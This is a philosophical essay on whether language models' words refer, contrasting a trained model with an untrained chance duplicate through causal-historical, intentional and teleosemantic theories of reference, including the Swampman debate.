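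Suppose someone asks M1 and M2 for a fact about an Italian mathematician, and both print "Peano taught in Bologna". The sentence comes from Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models*. Giuseppe Peano, best known for his axioms of arithmetic, taught in Turin. The sentence is false if "Peano" stands for him and "Bologna" for the city, but if "Peano" stands for nobody, the sentence can't be wrong about anyone.

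### From descriptions to chains

On an older view, associated with Gottlob Frege and John Searle, a name stands for whoever fits the descriptions that speakers attach to it. M2 prints the same descriptions alongside "Peano" as M1 does, such as "Italian mathematician", and Peano fits them, so M2's "Peano" seems to refer to him as well as M1's does. But descriptions are made of words too, and the view does not explain why M2's "Italian" should stand for anything.

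In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that the view also fails for people. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, but is wrong about him. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, gives the example of someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and concludes that Botticelli is a kind of pasta. That person can still correctly report that the others were talking about Botticelli.

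Kripke suggested that a name refers through a chain of uses. People name a child, others learn the name from them and pass it on, and a speaker at the far end of the chain refers to the person at its beginning. This is the causal-historical theory of reference, though Kripke called it a picture, not a theory. He added that whoever learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and decides to call a pet aardvark "Napoleon" has started a new chain. This condition causes most of the difficulty in applying Kripke's picture to machines.

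Hilary Putnam pointed out that speakers can also rely on experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" refers to elms because they use it for whatever experts call elms. Putnam also gave the standard example of a mark with no causal chain connecting it to what it resembles. An ant crawling over sand leaves a line that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and is not trying to draw anything. Putnam concluded that the line does not depict Churchill, and that it would not refer to him even if it spelled out his name.

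### The ants and the text message

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt Putnam's example to language models. In their version, you are at a picnic and notice that ants have formed a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, then texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything.

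Mandelkern and Linzen then remove nearly everything that might seem to connect Luke to Peano. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article containing the same mistake, and his only substantial belief about Peano is false of him but true of Gödel. Luke's word still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it traces back to Peano, whereas the ants' pattern has no such origin.

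M1 resembles Luke in this respect. It prints "Peano" because people who used that name for Peano wrote the text it trained on. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that strings of symbols have histories, which can settle what a word stands for even if the word's user knows nothing about them. This is their reply to critics, who often object that a language model receives nothing but such strings. They compare the model to Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learns to hold ordinary conversations through the screen, most people would agree that he can refer to Peano.

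M2 resembles the ants because no text went into it, so it has no earlier uses of "Peano" to continue. On the causal-historical theory, M1's sentence may therefore be false, while M2's identical sentence is neither true nor false because its words refer to nothing.

Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that M1's words may refer. They argue that reference depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, and they treat the ordinary conversation of models such as ChatGPT as evidence that it does. M2 would converse in exactly the same ways, so if they are right about chains, ordinary conversation cannot be what makes a word refer. It is at most evidence that a chain exists, and in M2's case that evidence would be misleading.

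Baggio and Murphy describe a model that separates the causal-historical theory from the selection-based theories. It is trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and it becomes as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They ask whether its output would be of any philosophical interest and call the answer "fairly obvious", presumably meaning no. Unlike M2, this model has been trained through errors and corrections, so its states might have some function under a selection-based theory. But under the causal-historical theory, training matters only as a way of passing on other people's words, and this model has no reference to inherit because the marks it learned from never referred to anything.

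If a user asks M2 "Where did Peano teach?", however, M2 takes the name "Peano" in its answer from the question, and the user's name does have a chain leading back to Peano. "Peano" in the answer might then refer to him by way of the user, while "Bologna", which M2 supplied, still refers to nothing. M2 would have made only part of a claim, about a real man but no particular place. Whether "Peano" refers even in this case depends on what a chain needs besides cause and effect.

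### Can design do the work of intention?

Kripke held that reference requires an intention, and it is doubtful that M1 has any. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a very modest intention might be enough, namely an implicit aim to use words as one's community does. Small children have this aim and ants do not, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the philosopher Steffen Koch assumes that language models have no mental states in our sense and argues that names in their output refer anyway. In a later reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, he sets out the conditions for a name to refer. Someone must first attach the name to its bearer, by pointing or by description. A speaker who adds the name to her vocabulary must intend it to keep its reference. When she uses it later, she need only lack a conflicting intention.

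Koch argues that the intention serves to rule out cases like the aardvark, in which someone uses an existing name for something new. We need to know what people intend because they are free to do this, whereas a language model's developers built it to keep using words as its training text does. According to Koch, this design keeps the reference constant in M1, as the intention does in Luke's case.

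In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, the philosopher Mitchell Green disputes the claim about design. He points out that models place words in a space of numbers according to how they are distributed in text, which does not appear to be how people learn words. He also notes that a person can look at a beach ball and describe it as red, while a text-only model cannot. Koch replies that he was talking about what developers build models to do, not how the models do it, and that the theory never required speakers to recognise what they name. Both replies seem right. Green has a better point about people. If a woman who keeps saying "Obama" told us she had no intention of referring to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she was referring to him, even though she has no conflicting intention.

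M2 meets one of Koch's conditions, since it has no conflicting intentions. It fails the others because it never picked up the name from anyone and nobody built it to continue any practice. Koch's example of meaningless output is a random letter generator that happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher". M2 differs slightly because the randomness lies in its weights. Once they are fixed, it will consistently put "Kripke" and "philosopher" in the right places. That regularity makes no difference for Koch, but it might for Green.

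Green's alternative relies on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb but not what the sentence means. His words still have their usual meaning, so "mbwa" refers to dogs. If dust on a countertop settles into the same letters, it doesn't form words, because grammar had nothing to do with how the letters formed. Green allows that people could give the dust a meaning over time, as they did when they began using constellations to represent bears and swans. He concludes that language models' words carry their ordinary meaning because the models are sensitive to grammar.

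M2 is as sensitive to grammar as M1. If the subject of a sentence changes from singular to plural, M2 changes the verb. Taken literally, then, Green's condition implies that M2's words refer and that its sentence about Peano is false. He might resist this result because he writes of a machine "designed to convey information", and nobody designed M2. But then reference would depend on design rather than on sensitivity to grammar.

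Koch's objection fits M2 closely. Suppose he makes up a name, "Buguhajorishka", and uses it in a grammatical sentence, and by chance someone somewhere has that name. Koch has not referred to that person, because good grammar cannot connect a name to its bearer. Every name M2 prints is like "Buguhajorishka". Green can either add a condition about where the words come from, which excludes M2, or accept that coincidence is enough for reference. Koch seems to me to have shown that the second option has unacceptable consequences.

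### Is a history enough?

So far the dispute has been about whether M1 has the right kind of history. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts that a word's history can generally explain what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" refers to H2O on Earth and to a different chemical on Putnam's Twin Earth because the word's history involves a different liquid on each planet. Ostertag points out that every sample of water English speakers have named, drunk or washed in also contained oxygen. Oxygen is therefore as much a part of the word's history as H2O, so the history does not explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen.

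Bringing in experts does not easily solve this problem. Chemists are around oxygen whenever they are around water, and Ostertag cites evidence that what they count as water varies with the job. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction will accept a mixture that would ruin a study of isotopes. Something has to determine which uses matter, and Ostertag thinks this will be hard without the beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen hoped to leave out.

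A similar question arises for names. Every later use of Peano's name traces back to the event at which he got it, but that event also involved his parents. Something besides this chain of uses must therefore make the name refer to him rather than to them.

This is a good objection to history as a complete theory of reference, but less clearly one to M1. Whatever singled out the baby and not the parents did so in 1858, and Luke does not have to single out the baby again when he reads an article. If M1 can borrow a name at all, it can presumably borrow one whose reference people have already settled. That leaves Ostertag's other point, that on Kripke's view borrowing a name itself takes an intention. He concludes that if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deferring to other speakers, then nothing in principle stops their words from referring, but he doubts that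 either condition holds.

None of this supports the claim that M2's words refer to anything. Ostertag treats history as only part of what explains reference, but M2 lacks even that part.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) drop deference from their account of reference. In their example, an imaginary program called SmartCredit gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit and not of something else. The bank's explanation includes the program's training on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same initial program might have learned to estimate people's political affiliations. Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers have built theories of reference too closely around human beings. They propose a version for machines, in which a system can denote the dominant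 causal source of some of the information it received in training.

This is about as undemanding as a causal theory gets, but M2 still doesn't satisfy it because M2 had no training. The proposal also has a problem with M1. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, observe that millions of men are called Muhammad. If a bank's chatbot learned the name mostly from text about a famous boxer, the proposal implies that it would be talking about the boxer when it told some other Muhammad his credit score.

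### What the designers wanted

Wheeler agrees with Koch that trained models' words refer and that it matters that people wrote the training text. But he denies that any chain runs through the training. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which uses the books as data regardless of what Kant was trying to say. Training likewise uses people's posts only to work out which words are likely to follow which.

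Wheeler thinks a model's words get their reference from the people who designed it. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account and a bank. When the bank's computer sends a message offering "SAMUEL" the chance to shop for a car, the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. It refers to him because of the system the bank and its customers set up. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" also displays a truth without intending anything, because someone designed it to. ChatGPT's designers wanted true and relevant answers, and they built something that often gives them.

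Wheeler is also the only one of these philosophers to discuss a chance duplicate by name. He says that a "swamp-LLM", created by accident and not trained on anything people wrote, would not be providing truths. M2 has no designers whose purposes its words could serve. Someone might find M2 and use it as a reference tool, but this would not obviously be enough, because Wheeler looks for a thing's purpose in its origin.

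His objection to chains is weaker than his positive proposal. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's answers about its own training. He defends relying on them on the grounds that they reproduce public documentation, but then the documentation is the evidence, and it doesn't settle the matter. M1 learned statistics about "Peano" from sentences in which people referred to Peano, and a statistical process can still be a link in a chain. Koch and Wheeler disagree about whether it is the right kind of link.

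Wheeler's and Koch's views differ on a model that a laboratory trains on ordinary text just to measure how predictable English is, without caring whether the model's sentences are true. On Wheeler's account, those sentences would seem to have no truth value. On Koch's, they could still refer, since the laboratory built the model to continue the text as the people who wrote it would. M2 fails on both accounts, so it cannot help us choose between them.

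### Borrowing a public language

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks the debate has relied too much on theories of mental content. An animal's perception of food has to get its content without help from a language, but a speaker who says "Peano" uses a name that already has a meaning in a public language. Grindrod argues that this makes it easier for the speaker to mean something, and that a model without contentful mental states might be able to do so too.

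Grindrod uses two theories, the first from Gareth Evans, who described a name as a practice in which a community keeps information about someone. Producers have dealings with the person and can add to the information, while consumers only draw on it, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans also required an intention to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops that requirement.

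Grindrod's other theory is Millikan's account of words, which extends her account of biological function. A word survives because using it serves a function for both speakers and hearers, and a particular use is meaningful if that function helps explain why the word appeared. The function doesn't help explain why an ant traces a word, but Grindrod argues that it does help explain why M1 prints one, because training picked up the conditions under which people find the word useful.

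M2 prints all the information that the public practice contains about Peano. But it got none of that information from the practice, and the name's usefulness to English speakers plays no part in why M2 prints it, so M2 only appears to be a consumer. Much of Grindrod's evidence about trained models, like much of Mandelkern and Linzen's, is how flexibly the models answer questions, and M2 would answer just as flexibly.

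Unlike M1, M2 also raises the question of which public language its words would belong to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If these people wrote the same strings of letters as we do, training on their text would give the same weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that training is sensitive only to the statistics of the text. They use the example against Lederman and Mahowald, who argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that a model's output can derive its meaning from human text, roughly as a photocopy does, because the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. A defender of causal chains can reply that the model trained on English and the one trained on English* refer to different things despite having the same weights, much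 as Putnam's twins do with "water".

That reply doesn't work for M2. Another planet could have texts that match ours letter for letter. Its own mathematician called Peano taught in its own city called Bologna, but an early clerical error put Turin in all the records. A model trained there would have the same weights as M1 and would print "Peano taught in Bologna", but its sentence would be true. M2's weights match that model's as well as they match M1's. Nothing in M2 or its past connects its sentence to our Peano rather than theirs, so nothing makes the sentence false rather than true. The only reason to favour our Peano is that M2's readers live here.

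### When readers supply the meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think M1's words are no better off. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a shape in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and her listeners naturally take her to mean that. Most people would still say that her statement was false, so her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though the other interpretation is more natural.

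The intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it is enough that the animal concept led her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has anything similar. Its tokens often do not match words. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its input is language. They add that "bat" gets the same list of numbers whichever meaning applies.

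That last claim holds only for the numbers that enter the network. Later layers change them according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the numbers for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. So models can often distinguish the animal from the equipment when the context makes clear which is meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general argument still holds, because clustering the numbers does not connect them to bats. But they also accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson meant. So a text can be meaningful even if the machine that produced it has no intentions of its own. The question is whether training preserves enough of what people meant, which brings us back to Koch.

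If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, readers supply the "ersatz meaning" of a chatbot's text. They pretend that a competent English speaker wrote it and interpret it accordingly, as they might with an ant's trail. This can be a good way to learn. A reader who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer about "bats", does best to take the word to mean the animals. On this view, "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only under a reader's interpretation, whichever model printed it.

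Baggio and Murphy reach a similar position from a different theory of language. As internalists, they explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of language users. They object that causal chains suit names and words like "water" but not "democracy", "here" or "now". When a model prints "here", the word has no obvious location to pick out. Following P. F. Strawson, they also hold that it is people who refer, not words. The ants' pattern and Luke's message give a reader's mind the same data, and the difference is what the reader then assumes about where it came from.

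They worry that if a model's sentences are false only because of how users interpret them, checking a model becomes a dispute over interpretations. To avoid this, they suggest saying that a model's text is *about* whatever it would be about if a person had produced it, even though neither the model nor its words refer. A summary of physics papers is then about electrons, and a checker can compare it with what we know of electrons.

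This proposal treats M1 and M2 alike, since a person who wrote M2's sentence would be writing about Peano. It also implies that the output of the model trained on ant trails is about something, and that even the trails themselves are. That is hard to reconcile with Baggio and Murphy's dismissal of the ant-trail model. Their proposal seems closer to a sensible rule for readers than to a property that some texts have and others lack.

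### What a fact-checker would be checking

The theories give four answers about M2's sentence, and each describes the fact-checker's job differently.

| Status of "Peano taught in Bologna" when M2 prints it | Whose view leads there | What the fact-checker does |
|---|---|---|
| False, as it would be from M1 | Green, taken literally | Compares M2's claim with the record |
| Neither true nor false, though M1's sentence can be false | Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, Wheeler, Grindrod, Cappelen and Dever | Checks M1's claim, but with M2 checks what an English reader would take from the screen |
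| False only as a reader takes it, and the same goes for M1 | Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Chooses a helpful interpretation of either model's text and checks that |
| About Peano, and open to checking, though the name does not refer | Baggio and Murphy | Treats the text as if a person had written it |

The checker's results do not depend on which answer is right. Suppose she compares 1,000 sentences from each model with reference books and finds that 870 from each agree. She may be entitled to report that 87% of M1's claims are true, while on most of these views she should report that 87% of M2's sentences are true when read as English. Someone deciding whether to rely on the printed text can use either figure in the same way.

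Baggio and Murphy's worry about competing interpretations is therefore less serious than it sounds. Taking the text "as a reader takes it" need not let each reader choose any interpretation. If the checker states that she will read everything as present-day English, nearly everyone will agree that Peano did not teach in Bologna. The facts in reference books don't become matters of opinion because the text on the screen had no author.

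M1 and M2 differ in where their mistakes come from. M1 may print "Bologna" because a web page in its training data had the wrong city, or because many pages mention Peano together with a mathematician who did teach there. Developers can look for the cause, remove any page responsible and train the model again. M2's mistake has no such source because M2 was never trained, though developers could still change its weights so that it prints "Turin".

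The difference can also matter when a sentence is ambiguous. Suppose M2's owner defends the sentence by saying it is about another Peano, a schoolteacher who worked in Bologna for thirty years. If Luke had written it, the checker could ask him which Peano he meant. If M1 had produced it, she could investigate which Peano the training text was about, and on a causal theory that would be relevant evidence. With M2 she has only the surrounding text, and if that fits both men, there is nothing more to discover about which of them the sentence is about.

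## Can the case be dismissed because no such thing exists?

Many philosophers think that a theory which denies thoughts to an exact double of a person must be false. Defenders of teleosemantics often reply that a theory of representation only has to be right about real things, and no Swampman is known to exist. This reply works only if there is an independent reason to think that past selection is part of what representation is, as H2O is part of what water is, and the defenders disagree about what that reason might be. The claim that there are no real cases also needs qualifying for software, because very small untrained networks can match trained ones by chance.

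### The objection at full strength

Swampman finds himself standing in water, wades out and sits down on the dry bank. The natural explanation is that he noticed he was wet and wanted to be dry. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) raises this point against teleosemantics, which he defends. He allows that a double of himself might be unable to think about his wife or Nelson's Column, because it has had no contact with either, but he finds it odd to deny that the double can represent the wetness of the water around it.

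This version of the objection concedes the cases on which Davidson was most persuasive, such as recognising a friend. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* reports that Joe Levine suggested a similar concession in 1996. People who think they are imagining water that isn't H2O are really imagining a watery substance that isn't H2O, so it seems possible to think about watery substances without thinking about water, and perhaps Swampman can do that. The paper denies that this follows, but the objection would succeed if Swampman had even a single representation.

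In 1997 David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson added an argument about what people care about, which Papineau (2001), in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, retells in a simpler form. Surgeons of the future use silicon implants to help patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. One night, molecules drifting about the laboratory happen to form a perfect replica of an implant, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. It works as well as the real one would have. If the patient later found out where it came from, it would be absurd to complain that it had the wrong history. (The implant has to form by chance because an ordinary one might get a function from the technician who designed it.)

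Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student at King's College London, asked Papineau whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs or desires. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing a person is worse because people have plans, projects and relationships, and a creature without contentful states would have none of these. Louise Antony had already published an article titled "Equal Rights for Swamp-Persons" in 1996.

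Until then, Papineau had held that a good theory can justify rejecting a few intuitions. He had easily rejected one about what counts as a belief, but he could not reject one about whom we may kill.

### The comparison with water

In 2001 Papineau offered a new defence, which separated the role a belief plays from the state that fills it. People ordinarily pick out the belief that it is raining by its causes and effects. Rain usually produces it, and it makes people take umbrellas, which keep them dry if it really is raining. Papineau treats teleosemantics as the discovery that, in the actual world, the states that fill such roles are ones that past selection shaped for the purpose. He compares this to chemistry, where people picked out water as a colourless, tasteless, drinkable liquid and chemists discovered that it was H2O.

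A thirsty traveller in an alien desert might find a pool of something that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. The traveller would be foolish to refuse it, but that has no bearing on whether water on Earth is H2O. Papineau makes the same argument about the chance implant. People care about the role, and in the actual world only states with a history of selection fill it. An imagined world in which something else fills that role is no evidence against teleosemantics.

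Real Swamppeople could count against teleosemantics, depending on how common they were. Papineau accepts that chemists might set aside a few odd samples, such as rare molecules of heavy water, to keep their theory simple. But if Swamppeople were common, many of the states that fill the belief role would have no history of selection, and teleosemantics would be false.

In this form, the defence doesn't require anyone to deny that Swampman thinks. "Belief" might name whatever fills the role of belief in the actual world, in which case Swampman has no beliefs. But he has plenty if the word names the role itself, or whatever fills it in the world being described. In 2001 Papineau thought the choice between these readings was a question about English that teleosemantics could leave open.

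That settles the question about eating Swamppeople, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied in 2002 that it made the theory hard to tell apart from functionalism, the view that a belief is whatever plays a certain causal role. They had a point, because selection-based theories use history to explain how a state can be wrong. If Swampman has beliefs in his own world, some of them are presumably false, and something other than history must make them false.

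Kim (2021) attacks the same neutrality in *Explanation and modality*. Kim's principle is that if one property explains what another property is, nothing could have the second without the first. If being H2O is what it is to be water, the refreshing liquid in the alien desert isn't water. Similarly, if past selection is what makes a state a belief about rain, no state in any possible world could be a belief about rain without that past. A merely possible Swampman with beliefs would then refute the theory, so Kim concludes that its defenders must confront the case directly. By 2022 Papineau had given up his neutrality, and he now holds that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

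### Is history like H2O?

Peter Schulte, who defends teleosemantics himself, argued in 2020 that the comparison with chemistry fails. As Papineau reports the argument, people also had to discover that water is the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth, but nobody thinks this is what makes something water. Being H2O is a better candidate because it explains the features by which people recognise water, such as its being liquid at ordinary temperatures.

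A history of selection does not seem to explain the features by which people recognise beliefs. Your belief that it is raining makes you reach for an umbrella because of how your brain is wired now, and Swampman's wiring would make him reach for one too. Likewise, the language model M1 prints "Canberra" because of its weights, so M2, which has the same weights, would print it too.

Schulte enlarges the role to include the common idea that a false belief falls short of a standard, which he thinks a history of selection can explain. Swampman's states would then fill only the causal part of the role, which might be why he seems to have beliefs when he doesn't.

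Papineau is not convinced. If the standard is a real obligation to believe the truth, evolution can't supply it. Our knuckles may have evolved for hitting, but that gives nobody a reason to hit anyone. If the standard is only a convention, like the one against wearing socks with sandals, theories that don't appeal to history can also supply it, since they too divide beliefs into true and false. A defender could insist that people already think of beliefs as designed to be true, but this is what the critics deny.

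Papineau's reply raises a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who argue that M2 has no content because nothing makes some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Papineau is one of the main defenders of selection-based theories, but he thinks theories that ignore history can also explain that difference. If he is right, Coelho Mollo and Millière need another reason to deny that M2 has content.

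### Swamp cows and real kinds

In a 1996 symposium on Swampman in the journal *Mind and Language*, Karen Neander instead compared him with a swamp cow, a chance replica of a cow. Biologists classify animals by descent, so the replica is not a cow, even if it gives milk. Hardly anyone thinks biologists should change their definition to include it. By the same reasoning, philosophers need not give up a historical account of belief just because Swampman seems to have beliefs.

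Millikan, writing in the same issue, agreed with Neander about biology but asked what difference the dispute made. It might be merely verbal, like the one William James described about a squirrel on a tree trunk. A man walks around the tree, but the squirrel keeps moving so that its stomach always faces him. He has gone around the squirrel in one sense and not in another, and there is nothing more to find out. To show that the question about Swampman is not merely verbal, Millikan asked what makes a group of things worth studying together.

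A real kind, in her terminology, is a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so you can learn about the rest by studying a few. Dissecting one frog teaches a student about frogs in general, because frogs get their genes from a common stock and selection removes harmful changes. Davidson belongs to at least two real kinds. He is human, so what we learn from other humans, such as that they salivate, very probably holds for him. At the moment Swampman appears, he and Davidson also form a kind defined by their exact inner structure. From Swampman you could learn that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which you could not learn by studying other people.

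No real kind includes both Swampman and you, except the kind that includes every physical object. Humans salivate, so Davidson probably does, so Swampman, his duplicate, probably does too. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on Davidson, and nothing else connects Swampman with the human race. Swamp creatures don't form a kind of their own either, since chance could equally produce an elephant, the Eiffel Tower or anything else. Millikan concludes that none of Swampman's organs can work properly or improperly. Thinking is no more his brain's function than being eaten is.

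This argument shows that psychologists could not extend what they know about humans to Swampman except by way of Davidson. The further conclusion that Swampman has no beliefs follows only if belief is a kind held together by history, like cow, rather than by structure, like gold. A lump of gold that formed by chance in a swamp would still be gold. Neander's comparison leaves the same gap because it doesn't establish whether belief is like cow or like gold.

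Millikan also argues, without relying on kinds, that what would set off Swampman's thoughts is not enough to determine what they are about. Davidson's wife would set off the thoughts we would take to be about her, but so might her sister Elise, if he saw her in the garden, or a lookalike in Australia. To rule these people out, we have to say which of Swampman's possible encounters count as normal. His thoughts about rabbits raise the same problem, since he might spend his time among mechanical rabbits at Disneyland. We can at least consider the conditions in which Davidson acquired each concept, but there are no such conditions for Swampman.

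Millikan openly puts the burden of proof on her opponents. She goes through several ways of picking out the right encounters without history and finds that each fails, though someone could still find a better one. Her challenge is still serious for anyone who claims that M2's states are about Canberra and not about everything else that would activate them.

### Why the features of representation go together

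Papineau tries to show that representation is a kind held together by history. He starts by observing that the members of a natural kind share many features that don't cause one another. Horses have manes and uncloven hooves, but their manes don't cause their hooves. When features regularly occur together like this, they must have a common cause, which Papineau takes to be the essence of the kind.

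The common cause differs between types of kind. For water, it is molecular structure. Copies of *Moby Dick* share all their words because they come from one original. Swifts, insect-eating bats and dragonflies share sharp senses and an ability to swoop because selection shaped each group separately for catching insects in flight, rather than because they inherited these features from a common ancestor. Papineau calls this last sort of group a functional kind.

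He argues that representation is also a functional kind, because animals' representational systems tend to share five features:

- One part produces an inner state, and another part responds with behaviour suited to the circumstances.
- Different states correspond to different circumstances, as when a frog has separate signals for flies in different directions.
- The system can recognise the same thing in varying conditions, such as a leopard seen from several angles.
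- It builds its final representations out of intermediate ones, such as representations of edges.
- Conditioning adjusts the system during the animal's life.

Many of these systems evolved independently, as sophisticated eyes did in dozens of lineages. Papineau concludes that the features occur together because selection repeatedly favoured animals that could fit their behaviour to their circumstances.

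This answers Schulte by changing what needs explaining. The wiring of one brain explains why that brain's states behave as they do, but only similar histories explain why so many unrelated animals have wiring with the same five features.

It is less clear that the answer justifies dismissing Swampman. If lightning produced a swift that spent its days catching flies, Papineau would have to say it was not an aerial insectivore, since on his account nothing can be one unless selection shaped it for catching insects. But the phrase seems to describe only how an animal feeds. A critic can accept that selection explains why there are so many flying insect-eaters without making selection part of what it is to be one, and can say the same about representation.

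Language models also fit the account awkwardly. M1 has producers and consumers, intermediate states, and some ability to recognise the same subject in different wordings, but these features came from gradient descent, not from natural selection acting on animals. If Papineau counts training as selection, as he counts some kinds of learning, M1 can belong to the kind but M2 cannot; otherwise, neither model belongs.

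### Two laboratories and one Swampman

Richmond accepts that Millikan's reply defeats Swampman as an example of something with representations, but thinks philosophers should use Swampman to illustrate how scientific explanations work. He compares this to teaching a physics student who has read that quantum mechanics involves "observers" and infers that it requires consciousness. A teacher might ask the student to imagine a universe without consciousness, in which a physics laboratory pops into existence and runs a standard experiment. Quantum mechanics would explain the result as well as it does here, so its explanations do not depend on consciousness. The universe doesn't need to exist, because the teacher is not offering it as an example of anything.

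Richmond applies this method to history by imagining Swampman in one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson in another. Neither group of scientists knows which man it has. Both groups study their subject's memory and perception and describe what they find in terms of representations. Richmond argues that the group with Swampman would do just as well at predicting his behaviour and explaining how his brain produces it. These explanations therefore don't rely on a history of selection. If what representation is depends on its role in such explanations, as many teleosemanticists agree, then history is not part of what representation is.

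He compares the case with real experiments that remove one thing at a time. Researchers disable an area of an animal's brain to see whether the animal can still perform a task, or they show a toad cardboard shapes to learn which features of its prey make it snap. Nobody rejects the toad experiment because the cardboard is not a real insect. Such experiments can mislead if something else does the job of what the researchers removed, but it is hard to see what could do the job of history in Swampman's case.

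Papineau has already conceded part of this, writing that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works at present. He needs history only to explain why the same features appear together in so many animals. Richmond's laboratories don't test that claim, because each has a single subject. The two philosophers therefore disagree mainly about which explanations should decide what representation is. Richmond chooses explanations of how an individual performs a task, which fits how neuroscientists usually attribute representations. Someone who says a rat's brain contains a map normally wants to explain how the rat finds its way.

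### Real creatures without a history

Some critics meet the demand for real cases with organisms whose traits are too new for selection to have favoured them. Richmond mentions several of these critics, including Uwe Peters, who developed the idea in 2014. Peters considers the first animal born, through a mutation, with an inner state R that occurs when something important, such as a predator, is nearby. R makes the animal flee, so it lives longer and has many offspring, which inherit R. According to teleosemantics, R can represent predators in the offspring, where it has been through a generation of selection, but it represents nothing in the parent, even though the parent flees from predators in the same way.

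Every type of representation that evolved must have had a first owner, so there would be many such animals. Peters anticipates the reply that evolution is gradual and that the first R hardly differed from what came before. A tiny difference is enough for his argument, provided that representation began at some point.

Peters's animals are real, but they are less persuasive than Swampman, which seems to think because it can do everything Davidson does, including discuss philosophy. A primitive animal with one new reflex doesn't obviously represent anything, so a teleosemanticist can deny that it does without shocking anybody. Richmond also points out that people can argue endlessly about such cases, since the new trait may get a function from some older mechanism.

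Training provides a similar case, though Peters does not discuss it. A network's random starting weights may include a combination that already responds to something useful. Training then preserves that combination because it reduces errors. On selection-based theories, the combination represents nothing at first and something later, even if the weights barely change. Real cases like this are probably common, but few people have firm intuitions about whether an untrained network represents anything.

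### Explaining the intuition away

Anyone who denies that Swampman has contentful states still has to explain why that is so hard to believe. Ryder (2010) tries to do this in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, citing Fred Dretske's example of a whirlwind that assembles a car identical to his Toyota Tercel. The needle of the new car's fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but Dretske expected people to agree that the gauge doesn't represent the amount of fuel, because it has no function.

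Ryder supports the same verdict on Swampman with a theory of how the brain forms concepts. He describes a machine that takes in a hat, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould and casts a small plastic hat. The plastic hat represents the hat that went in, which Ryder calls its template. If the machine breaks down and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob does not represent Elvis. Ryder argues that the cerebral cortex is a similar machine that reproduces regularities in the world instead of shapes. Most people accept that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, whom he never met. If the concept of red also needs a template, Swampman has no concept of red either.

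Ryder then restores much of what he has denied Swampman. Swampman's brain matches Davidson's house as well as Davidson's does, and Swampman can use the match to find his way around, just as a hiker could use a rock that happened to have the shape of the house. Ryder therefore lets us assign Swampman's states a "pragmatic" content, based on what they match and what he applies them to. We can say that he opened a door because he expected to see his mother. Ryder even allows him beliefs and desires, defined by their causal roles, but nothing about Swampman himself determines what would make those beliefs true.

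To weaken the intuition further, Ryder introduces Swampwoman, who looks like Millikan but whose brain matches the world badly. She copes poorly, and few people would say she has many false beliefs about Millikan's cats. It seems better to say that her states aren't about anything. If an accident scrambled Millikan's own brain in the same way, we would be more willing to say that she had false beliefs about her cats. The example suggests that Swampman seems to have thoughts partly because he behaves so successfully. But a critic who ties content to successful behaviour can also explain the example, because Swampwoman's states rarely help her do anything and so, on that view, have little or no content.

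Ryder acknowledges that his account depends on his theory of the cortex, for which he claims considerable evidence, but his idea of pragmatic content is useful without that theory. A fact-checker who decides to read M2's sentences as English assigns them content in much the same way.

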